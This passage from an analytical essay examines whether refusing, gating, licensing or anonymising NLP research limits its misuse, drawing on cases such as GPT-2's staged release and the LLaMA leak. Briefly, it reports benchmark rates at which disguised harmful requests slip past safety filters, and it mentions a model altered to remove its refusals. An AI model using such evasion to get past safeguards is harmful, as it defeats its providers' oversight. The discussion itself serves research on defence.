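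Google's decision to stop working with the Department of Defense is the best-known corporate refusal. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) recounts that many other technology companies then competed for the department's contracts. Google later returned to defence work itself. Its absence may have delayed or weakened particular projects, but it did not leave the department without willing suppliers.

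### Forbidding a line of research

If single refusals achieve so little, the research community or the state could try to ban a whole line of research. Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argue against this in *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009). According to Kaffee and colleagues' summary, their objections are that bans cannot be enforced internationally, that laws are imprecise and soon go out of date, and that people could exploit those laws for parochial interests. It is also hard to predict which advances will be harmful. Marchant and Pope would rather forbid the misuse itself. That makes sense for fraud, but a law against misuse offers little protection from a government that monitors its own citizens, because the government writes the law.

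Hagendorff uses the term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too dangerous to produce or share. Hagendorff thinks restricting foundational research would be a mistake, since most machine learning is general-purpose. In Hagendorff's view, limits are reasonable only for very specific applied work, such as generating fake media, and even these would undermine scientific freedom. In NLP, this would mean not restricting language modelling but perhaps discouraging a tool that infers people's sexual orientation from their posts.

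Kaffee and colleagues credit this argument to a 2011 article by Kempner, Merz and Bosk, but the sentence they quote is from Hagendorff, who is missing from their bibliography. They probably confused the two because Hagendorff cites the 2011 article and both titles contain "forbidden knowledge". Kaffee and colleagues also present Marchant and Pope as taking the opposite view, although both papers oppose broad bans.

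Abstaining could also leave people unaware of a danger. Hagendorff discusses Kosinski and Wang, who built software that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They defended publication by arguing that silence could deprive people of the chance to protect themselves, and policymakers of the chance to legislate. This argument is serious when a defence exists, as when a company can fix a software flaw. It is weaker here because people can do little to hide their faces, and the governments most likely to misuse the software are the least likely to legislate against it.

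### What happens after someone refuses

No study seems to have checked whether somebody else did the work after NLP researchers declined a task or a funder. The closest evidence comes from related groups.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) examines what software engineers do about their ethical concerns, drawing on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and insecure employment and their organisations' incentives limited what they could attempt. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a separate survey of 421 developers, in which more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. They had either not foreseen the problem or not felt able to refuse.

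Acting together may work better than declining alone. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and examines several successful campaigns, which show that workers can sometimes change a company's decisions. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because the case studies are of successes and quiet failures are less likely to leave a record. NLP academics also have no single employer to put pressure on.

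In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues used patents to trace research into later use, linking more than 19,000 computer vision papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Among papers with at least one such patent, the share cited in surveillance patents rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. They identified surveillance patents by keyword, and a citation does not prove that anyone built the invention or that it depended on the paper.

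Even so, one laboratory's withdrawal would hardly have changed the pattern, because Kalluri and colleagues found that the link to surveillance was normal across institutions, countries and subfields. The United States and China produce far more of the papers that lead to surveillance patents than any other country, according to Nature Asia (2025), and researchers in one cannot expect those in the other to follow if they decline such work.

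A similar study of NLP papers would show how much of the field's work ends up in surveillance patents, but not what refusals prevent. To measure that, someone would need to record which projects researchers declined, then check whether the funder found someone else to do the work and how long it took. Funders could supply some of this data, since they know who turned down their money and who accepted it next.

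## Does restricting access to data, code and models keep them from misusers?

Researchers who take on a risky task can still decide who gets the results. Some participants in the 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues limited access to their data and code to prevent misuse. This stops a misuser only if the restriction holds and nothing nearly as good is available elsewhere.

### Degrees of openness

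Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a generative AI system on a scale from fully closed to fully open:

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Smaller versions first, larger ones later | The versions still to come | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
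| Hosted | A website or chat window | Who uses the model, and how | Midjourney |
| API (application programming interface) | A way for their own software to send the model requests | Much the same, though users can do more | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The trained model, without everything that went into it | At most, who may download it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model, code, training data and documentation | Nothing | BigScience's BLOOM |

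Staged release is hard to place on this scale because it describes when a model is released, not how people can access it. Anyone could download the smaller versions of GPT-2 while the larger ones were still closed. Gating is also separate from the kind of access, since a developer can vet people who use a model through a website as well as people who download it.

A developer gives up the most control when it moves from offering a model through an API to letting users download it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see what users ask for, limit how much they generate and close their accounts. It can't do this once users have the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because they can then run the model themselves with suitable software and hardware. Solaiman adds that downloading makes it easier for users to disable safety controls such as content filters.

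Those filters are imperfect even on a hosted service. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems that try to catch harmful requests to language models or harmful answers from them. On plainly worded harmful requests, the best system caught 94.9% and raised no false alarms. Disguised requests were harder to filter. The dedicated detector that caught the most, 95.3%, also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in similar disguises, which would make it hard to use in practice. GPT-5.2, used as a filter, caught 90.5% and wrongly flagged 15.9%. A persistent user will therefore sometimes succeed, but the failed attempts leave a record that the provider of a hosted service can act on.

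A university group is unlikely to run a hosted service for every paper it publishes, so most NLP researchers choose between keeping their data, code and models private, restricting who can get them, and releasing them publicly.

### How a gated dataset works

Many researchers share their datasets and models through Hugging Face, the company where Solaiman worked when writing about release. A gated download there goes roughly like this:

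1. The owner uploads the files and switches on the gate. Visitors can read the description but cannot download anything yet.
2. A visitor logs in and sees the conditions, then agrees to them and supplies whatever the owner asks for.
3. The site grants access automatically, or the owner decides on each request.
4. The user downloads the files. The owner can refuse further downloads but cannot take back the copy.

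According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which classified models on Hugging Face by the kind of gate they have, users of gated models often need only agree to share a username and an email address. For other models, they must provide more information or accept specific terms. An email address lets the model's owner contact the user if a problem arises, but it proves little about who that person is.

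When anyone reviews requests, it is usually the research team, whose members have no special training in vetting people. They can check that an applicant works at a university and has published in the field, but not what the applicant plans to do or who else will use the files. This is a serious weakness when the likely misuser is a government. For example, a request from the Minzu University laboratory that helps build China's monitoring software would come from a real researcher with a university address.

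Waibl and colleagues restricted access to all four of their project's datasets on Hugging Face. The most sensitive one contains 1,300 requests with a model's answers, 1,000 of them harmful. People who build filters need such answers for testing, but earlier datasets contain few because, as the team puts it, "genuinely harmful instructions should not be circulated publicly". Restricting access is a reasonable compromise between these two concerns. It mainly keeps the material away from casual readers, but it probably withholds little from a determined misuser, because the team generated the answers with a publicly available model that others had altered to remove its refusals. The team also did not check whether the harmful claims in the answers were correct, which makes the collection less useful as a manual.

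In *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for software that plays the civilian when police officers practise calming a tense encounter. They selected and transcribed 1,500 of about 5,000 videos from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. They released the anonymised transcripts for non-commercial research but withheld the audio and video, which contain people's voices and faces.

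The original videos were already public, though, and the paper lists the 23 social media sources they came from. Withholding the recordings means a misuser would have to repeat the selection to assemble the collection, but it doesn't make the recordings secret. The researchers could do little about the videos being public, since they did not post them.

Restriction can achieve more when the researchers hold the only copies. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 17,051 transcripts of video diaries by 238 people, who also rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms each day. An employer or insurer could misuse such data, which the participants had recorded only for the study. The researchers restricted access to the data and used secured storage and computers. A misuser would have to get past these protections, because the data is not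 also on a public website.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for delaying the release of the larger versions of its language model. The company feared that people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. A delay would give OpenAI time to study each version before releasing the next, other researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

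Meanwhile, OpenAI let four American institutions study the larger versions of GPT-2. Each institution signed a non-commercial agreement, used an interface that generated text without giving them a copy of the model, or did both. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, showing that such misuse was possible. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text on a ten-point scale, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91.

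OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full version. This was reasonable because the 774-million-parameter version was already public, and withholding a slightly more convincing one would have achieved little. But staged release can make each step seem small, so a developer may reach full release without ever establishing that the full model is safe.

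The delay did produce a tool for detecting GPT-2's output, which was right about 95% of the time. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both generated and human text. It would catch 9,500 of the generated posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so 84% of the posts it flagged would be false alarms. With 99.9% accuracy, only 9% would be false alarms.

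### Replication before the full release

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the makers of a similar model called Grover were also holding back their larger models. A student at the Technical University of Munich had planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The restriction was effective for about six months, largely because people who could have undermined it by releasing their own models chose not to.

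In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. Two master's students with no earlier experience in language modelling did most of the work. They adapted Grover's public code and collected their own training text. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied it. On most test datasets, the replica predicted text about as well as OpenAI had reported for GPT-2.

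The Brown team argued that withholding the model gave little protection because many others could also replicate it. The team also argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting generated text. The first argument is convincing for states and well-funded companies. But $50,000 and some months of work would have put off many spammers, and releasing the replica removed that obstacle. Others could have released a replica, but that does not show they were about to.

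Solaiman and colleagues also report that OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign of them writing the code to do so, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed their interest to media attention to the launch. This gives some weight to the doubts of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who told MIT Technology Review that gradual release was a good idea but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

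This monitoring could detect amateurs much better than professionals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Finding little misuse is therefore fairly good evidence that people who discuss their plans on public forums rarely misused the model, but weak evidence about the groups best able to run a large propaganda campaign.

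Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, also justified the exercise to MIT Technology Review by saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle risky research. Drawing a lesson from the exercise, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing their access over unflattering findings. A board could make the testing more honest, but it would not have prevented an independent replica like Brown's.

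### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and let only approved researchers download it. It said it would decide on applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. In March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, where users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central copy that Meta could delete.

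Solaiman had warned just before the leak that gating is unreliable for models people can download, because researchers share them within their circles and the developer cannot see it happen. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had leaked earlier, only 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

Restricting access also becomes less effective as more people are given access. If each of *k* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 0.5%, the chance of a leak is 2% with four recipients, the number of partners OpenAI had for GPT-2, and 92% with 500. A developer can lower *q* by vetting people more carefully, but a programme meant to give a whole field access will still be hard to secure, since a single leak is enough to let the model spread beyond the approved recipients.

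In June 2023, the chair and ranking member of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta how it had vetted researchers and what it had done to stop LLaMA from spreading. They noted that LLaMA would write a message from a fraudster posing as someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused, and said it was easy to imagine spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model. The actual uses they cited were milder, such as writing dating profiles and automating conversations on Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that researchers at Stanford University had built on LLaMA and taken offline after it gave false and troubling answers. Four months after the announcement, there was clear evidence that the restriction had failed, but little evidence that serious harm had followed.

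After a leak, a restriction on access can hinder honest researchers more than misusers. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that the Stanford team was withholding Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta, although anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms could already use the leaked model.

Restrictions seem to last longer when outsiders never receive a copy. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API from the start, and apparently no one has reported a leak of its weights, though outsiders used the API to work out the sizes of the API's models. But the restriction limited access only to GPT-3. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, built its own large language model, BLOOM, and released it openly.

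### When publication helps defenders

Researchers who publish risky work often argue that openness is a safeguard, because defenders can learn from the work too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this is true by comparing how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it.

An attacker gains from a publication only if they can use it and would not have had the knowledge anyway. One way to express this is as the product

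*gain* = *a*(1 − *d*)

where *a* is the chance that the attacker can apply the published work and *d* is the chance that they would have found or obtained the same thing without it. To take some invented numbers, a novice with *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0 gains 0.05. A skilled spammer with *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 gains 0.72, and a state laboratory with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.9 gains 0.1. Shevlane and Dafoe call the middle range the "Goldilocks zone", in which people are capable enough to use the research but not to produce it themselves.

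Who benefits from a release depends on what the researchers release. A new idea matters most to experts who had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Grover's developers made a similar distinction when they published its code and dataset immediately but, for several months, gave the weights of its larger versions only to researchers who emailed them.

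However, the gain measures how much an attacker's abilities change, not how much damage they then do. A small gain for a government that watches millions of people could do more damage than a large one for a spammer. In minority-language surveillance, the government has skilled researchers but needs suitable data, so a large set of labelled Uyghur posts might help it more than another paper on classification methods. A researcher with such a dataset has more reason to withhold it than to withhold the method.

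Defenders benefit from a publication only if a good defence exists and they can put it in place. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is why disclosing software flaws works well. A company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and the fix removes the flaw completely. Many misuses of AI instead exploit ordinary social habits, which are harder to change. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update cannot fix.

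Text generators offer a partial defence, because a model that writes fake news, such as Grover, can also help to recognise it. But when Grover's output was first filtered with its detector, the articles that got through were harder for the detector to catch. The detector improved again after training on many of those articles. Defenders therefore have to keep updating their detectors, and publishing a detector also helps people who want to evade it.

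The defence is even weaker for surveillance. Someone whose government runs a classifier over private messages gains little from knowing how it works, except a reason to write less freely. Publication might expose errors that embarrass the government, or help the makers of secure messaging software, but the government will still be able to classify text.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so this is not a general argument for secrecy. They also tell researchers to ignore the possibility that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is useful for a conference that is writing rules, but it is harder for one group with a finished model to accept, because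 the effect of that group's restraint depends on what others do, as it did for the groups that held back copies of GPT-2.

Supporters of openness give different reasons for it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay of GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but said they made openness more important. The respondent to van Miltenburg who favoured open source wanted critical scrutiny of the work. *Runaway LLaMA* argues that open projects such as BLOOM had so far done much more good than harm. That may well be right, but openness could do more good than harm overall without reducing misuse.

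The senators who wrote to Meta accepted that open access lets more people find and fix a model's weaknesses. But they noted that a misuser can keep using an old copy of an open model, whereas the developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone.

### Taking abilities out of a model

Since copies leak, developers can also try to make the model itself less useful to misusers, for example by removing harmful material from its training data. Unlike access restrictions, this protection is present in every copy, including leaked ones.

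How much a developer achieves by removing harmful material from training data depends on how capable the model is otherwise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that removing cyberattack material cuts a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. The model now fails twice as much of the test, but if the developer's previous model scored 30%, the new one still scores 50 points higher. It would have gained 60 points without the removal, so the removal prevented a sixth of the improvement in hacking ability.

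This could happen because hacking draws on general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer usually wants a model to have. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable data can also train the model further, which might restore some of the ability it lost. A test score shows only what the model could do when it was tested, so it doesn't show how well the protection will last.

Filtering the training data should work best when the harmful ability depends on specialised facts that the rest of the data does not contain. It is poorly suited to many of the misuses that concern NLP researchers. A model that can classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative can already do most of what is needed to classify posts about the government in the same way. Removing political posts from its training data might make it less accurate, but it could still detect approval and anger.

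Another approach is to make a model hard to adapt to a particular task. Kaffee and colleagues cite work by Henderson and colleagues (2023) that builds this "task blocking" into a language model. Its stated aim is to make harmful uses more expensive, which is more realistic than preventing them. The extra expense could matter to a spammer who needs to make a profit, but much less to a government that is already paying for a model that nobody else wants to build.

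### What restrictions cost other researchers

Other researchers need data and models to check published results. Ganesan and colleagues, for example, used a sample of their diaries to test a model that predicted post-traumatic stress. When they split the diaries at random between training and testing, the model's average error was 0.52, lower than the 0.66 from guessing the average. When they tested it on people whose diaries were not in the training data, its error was 0.76, higher than the 0.62 from guessing. This is a warning for anyone who builds such systems, but researchers without access to the diaries cannot repeat the test on the same data. Protecting the participants justifies that restriction.

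Outsiders can study a hosted model's answers but not its inner workings, and the company that hosts it may change or retire it before anyone repeats an experiment. Solaiman also points out that closed release leaves the most important decisions to a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries.

Releasing something on request works only if somebody answers. The Brown team tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about the model and its evaluation and got no useful reply. OpenAI had also published little about how it cleaned the training text, so the students had to guess. One case does not show how common this is, but researchers have little incentive to answer requests, since doing so takes time and earns little credit. The student who knows the data best may also have left by the time a request arrives. Researchers who restrict access to a dataset could publish how many requests they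 received, approved, refused and left unanswered. These counts would show how many people the restriction keeps out, but not how many of them were misusers.

Access is also unequal. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with its four GPT-2 partners, all of them in the United States. Researchers elsewhere who wanted to build a detector had to wait for the public release, unless they had $50,000 or a sponsor like Google to replicate the model. Staged release therefore holds back poor researchers along with poor misusers, and does little to stop rich misusers.

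Speakers of less common languages may lose the most when developers restrict access to models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that multilingual language models such as M-BERT can carry over what they learn in one language to another. When the weights are public, people can adapt these models to languages that have too little text to train a model from scratch. A Tibetan speaker could use one to build a spelling checker or a translation tool. The Chinese government could use the same model to monitor what Tibetan speakers write. If the developers withhold the model, the government has more money than Tibetan speakers do to build a replacement.

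## Do licences and terms of use bind the people who reuse the work?

Researchers cannot take back a dataset or model once other people have downloaded it, but legal terms may still apply to the copies. Terms can also distinguish between uses that look the same to software. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. A filter that blocks one will also block the other, but a licence can permit emails and forbid fraud.

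### Three legal tools

A research-only licence lets people use a dataset or model for research, usually only if the research is non-commercial. Adding one takes the researcher almost no effort, but it restricts the setting in which people use the work, not the harm they do with it. The Minzu University laboratory could truthfully say that its research is non-commercial, while a start-up that wanted to build a Uyghur spelling checker would not be allowed to use the work. Such licences are also hard to enforce. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) notes that companies obtained MegaFace, a collection of face photographs, although 69% of the images had licences prohibiting commercial use.

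A data-use agreement is a contract that the recipient signs before getting the data. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) write in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that it usually specifies the exact dataset, who may use it and for what purposes. The researcher at least knows who agreed to these terms. But if a recipient leaks the data, people who obtain the copy won't have signed the agreement.

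Contractor and colleagues proposed behavioural-use licences for AI, called Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), as a less extreme option than withholding a model. These licences forbid only listed uses. One sample clause forbids using a sentiment classifier to identify people's gender or race. The wording needs to be specific. An older licence for JSON, a data format, required that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and they remark that most users can probably convince themselves they are not doing evil.

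### The licence for BLOOM

The licence that BigScience (2022) wrote for its language model BLOOM lists 13 prohibited uses. One is "To generate or disseminate verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others", which covers much covert propaganda. Another is providing information for law enforcement or the administration of justice, so a court may not use BLOOM to predict prison terms as Chen and colleagues' model does. The list also forbids harming people on the basis of their social behaviour, which would probably cover tracking dissidents, although it does not mention surveillance by name.

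Anyone who fine-tunes BLOOM and shares the result must include the BLOOM licence's restrictions in their own licence as an enforceable provision. They must also give recipients a copy of the original licence and require their own users to comply. These duties apply even if they only offer the model as a hosted service. The definition of a derived model also includes one trained on BLOOM's output to behave similarly, even if it contains none of BLOOM's weights.

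According to the explanation of the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which is closely related to BLOOM's licence, a derived model may have any licence that includes the use restrictions. A company could therefore sell a chatbot based on BLOOM, but its customers would still have to accept the ban on harmful falsehoods.

Licence restrictions reach later users only if everyone who shares the work passes them on. BigScience also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it is hard to see how it could do that with a copy on a computer it does not control.

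### How common the clauses are

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted licences on Hugging Face. RAIL licences covered 1% of the licensed model repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 of 174,163) in January 2024. These licences ranked only fourth by downloads, so they were less common among the most popular models.

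Developers of text-to-image models used these licences most, following the example of Stable Diffusion, so some of the growth probably came from people who modified Stable Diffusion and kept its licence. This is modest evidence that a restriction can carry over from one model to the next, at least on a site that displays the licence beside each model.

Many popular models still have no such terms. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the total, but neither the models' descriptions nor their mostly permissive licences mention it, so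 users could easily miss it.

### How a restriction gets lost

Suppose a team releases Uyghur social media posts, labelled by sentiment, under a licence that forbids surveillance and requires users to pass the ban on. The ban could disappear at any of these steps:

1. **Dataset.** Someone merges the posts with 20 other datasets and uploads the collection with the licence field blank.
2. **Fine-tuned model.** A developer trains a model on the collection, sees no restriction and publishes the model under a permissive licence.
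3. **Application.** A programmer writes a monitoring tool that loads the model, and publishes the code under another permissive licence. A police force installs the tool without ever seeing the ban.

Licence restrictions can get lost without anyone deliberately removing them, and this seems to be common. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets from their sources to their later uses. Popular hosting sites omitted licence information for more than 70% of them and had errors for about half. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* explains that restrictions often get lost as people combine datasets into collections and then recombine the collections. The audit's journal version, *A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, adds that datasets in languages with little available text tend to have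 restrictive licences. Wrong licence labels may therefore matter most for the languages in which surveillance software is hardest to build.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences through to applications. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code to check that each program loaded the model rather than just mentioning it. This left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models.

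Non-commercial terms carried over from dataset to model in 20.7% of cases, and from model to application in 6.7%. If the two steps are independent, about 1.4% of such terms (0.207 × 0.067) carry over through both. The true figure may be higher, because the study used separate categories for licences that combine a non-commercial clause with certain other conditions. Licences written for machine learning, a category that includes behavioural-use licences, carried over from model to application in 0.4% of cases.

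Jewitt and colleagues found that 35.5% of the links between a model and an application violated the model's licence, but this figure depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Under the European Union's compatibility rules, which were designed for ordinary software, the rate was only 3.2%. Most of the difference comes from applications with permissive licences that use models with machine-learning licences. These account for 109,214 of the 128,568 violations, and without them the 35.5% rate would fall to about 5%.

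The higher figure is better evidence that licence information gets lost than that developers breach licences. A program that downloads BLOOM from Hugging Face to the user's computer arguably doesn't distribute BLOOM, and the original licence is still on the model's page, though few people who run the program will visit it. A missing clause also doesn't mean that anyone did what it prohibited. For example, an application that translates recipes can omit every restriction in BLOOM's licence without harming anyone.

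Developers also neglect much easier conditions. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. In a later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and examined the 28,724 in which all three had permissive licences. Even when a model came with the proper notice, only 5.75% of applications kept it. Yet 74.2% of applications had complete licence documents for their own code, so the developers evidently knew how to provide them. Developers who leave out a short copyright notice seem unlikely to copy out 13 prohibited uses.

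### Datasets that their creators withdrew

Researchers who discover a problem with a dataset after release can withdraw it, but others may go on using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers citing three datasets for recognising faces or people. The creators of two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), the study found that published papers had used datasets hundreds of times months after their withdrawal.

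Unclear licences and derived datasets were both part of the problem. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* reports that at least 20 datasets incorporated and extended Labeled Faces in the Wild. Someone who downloads a derived dataset may not know where the pictures came from, let alone whether the original dataset is still available.

Use of a withdrawn dataset may fade with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier count made after the dataset was withdrawn. The two searches may have used different methods, so the real decline could be smaller.

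All of these datasets contain images. NLP probably has the same general problem, because people copy and merge text datasets too, but the numbers may differ. Text often ends up in very large training collections, where a withdrawn dataset would be harder to notice than in a paper about face recognition. The evidence also concerns researchers who publish their work, and they are presumably more careful about terms than people who intend harm.

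### Can anyone enforce the terms?

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, so its force depends on what the researcher owns. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, which they say courts could view as purely functional. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) explain in *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* that text outside the public domain generally belongs to whoever produced it, and that the platform it came from may impose its own terms. A team that builds a dataset from forum posts can therefore probably license its labels but not the posts. Licences for code are more likely to be enforceable, since American courts have treated code as copyrightable and have enforced the conditions of open-source licences.

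Without copyright, a researcher can still rely on a contract, but only against someone who agreed to it. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, if users had no real notice of them. The researcher has a stronger case if users must accept the terms before downloading the work.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no company that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over the terms on its models. Companies had only suspended some accounts. They had many opportunities to sue, because people had widely used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the licences almost universally prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images in August 2024, but under California law rather than a developer's licence. In 2026, Chae and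 colleagues still doubted that use policies had legal force unless developers wrote them into a binding licence. Even then, the developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with it.

Henderson and Lemley think courts have good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, which can also deter honest research and protect companies from competition. They would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly.

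### Whom the terms restrain

A licence will not stop someone who already plans to break the law, such as a fraudster. It also will not stop a government building software to monitor its citizens, since a university team in another country has little prospect of winning a case against it. Contractor and colleagues reply that licences can still influence companies, whose lawyers check the terms of software before employees use it. This is plausible for a large firm with a reputation and money to lose, but they offer no measurements. The many applications that dropped their models' terms suggest that such checks are far from universal. A licence could still matter for surveillance if the government depends on a foreign supplier that is subject to the courts of its own country.

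Careful researchers pay attention to terms as well. In its guidance for the Responsible NLP Checklist, ACL Rolling Review tells authors to state the licences of the artefacts they use, and says that derivatives of research-only data should not be used outside research. But terms that mainly restrain careful people can also do harm. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, an online discussion, a researcher in linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text, objected to the rule that users must disclose when text is machine-generated. Such a notice would draw attention to text that is supposed to look unremarkable. Dissidents could use steganography to get past a censor, so the clause might hinder people who want to help them while the censor ignores it.

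A licence can also give a hosting site grounds to remove a model or dataset. If someone uploads a version of BLOOM and advertises it as a tool for harassment, the site can take it down for breaching the licence without having to decide whether it is illegal. Removal makes a model or dataset harder to find, but it does not delete copies elsewhere. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* reports that people kept downloading MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, after its creators took it down. For researchers who cannot afford to sue, Contractor and colleagues suggest forming groups that publicly list violations and find lawyers willing to work for free.

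## Does anonymising a text dataset protect the people in it?

Unlike a licence, anonymisation removes information from the dataset, so it can still help when a copy reaches someone who ignores the terms. It is meant to stop that person from finding, exposing or targeting the people in the data, for example by identifying whoever wrote a post criticising a government. It does not stop anyone from using a model trained on the data to harm other people.

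### Anonymous and pseudonymous data

A direct identifier, such as a full name or an email address, is enough on its own to identify a person. Quasi-identifiers, such as a job, a town or a date, can identify someone only when combined. Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, cite estimates that the combination of gender, birth date and postal code uniquely identifies between 63% and 87% of the US population.

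Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify a person from it, directly or indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use. Researchers can then share it freely, because privacy law no longer applies. Pseudonymised data has no direct identifiers, often because a code replaces each name, but it is still personal data, so the law covers it.

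Most NLP work on anonymising text removes a fixed list of details such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Pilán and colleagues call this de-identification and argue that it falls short of anonymisation, because there is no complete list of the details that can identify a person. Removing names may be enough for an author to answer the Responsible NLP Checklist's question about people named in the data, but it often leaves those people identifiable.

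### Cleaning a post

Suppose a team wants to release this invented post from a local forum:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, the only midwife in Port Ellery. Since the flood on 3 March I've been driving the school bus as well. Ring me on 555-0142 if you can cover Thursday.

The work goes roughly like this:

1. A program finds the name and the phone number. It usually combines named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations, with fixed patterns for things like phone numbers.
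2. The team deletes these details or puts placeholders in their place. If it uses the same code, such as "User 17", in all of Dana's posts, it can still follow one author over time, but so can everyone else.
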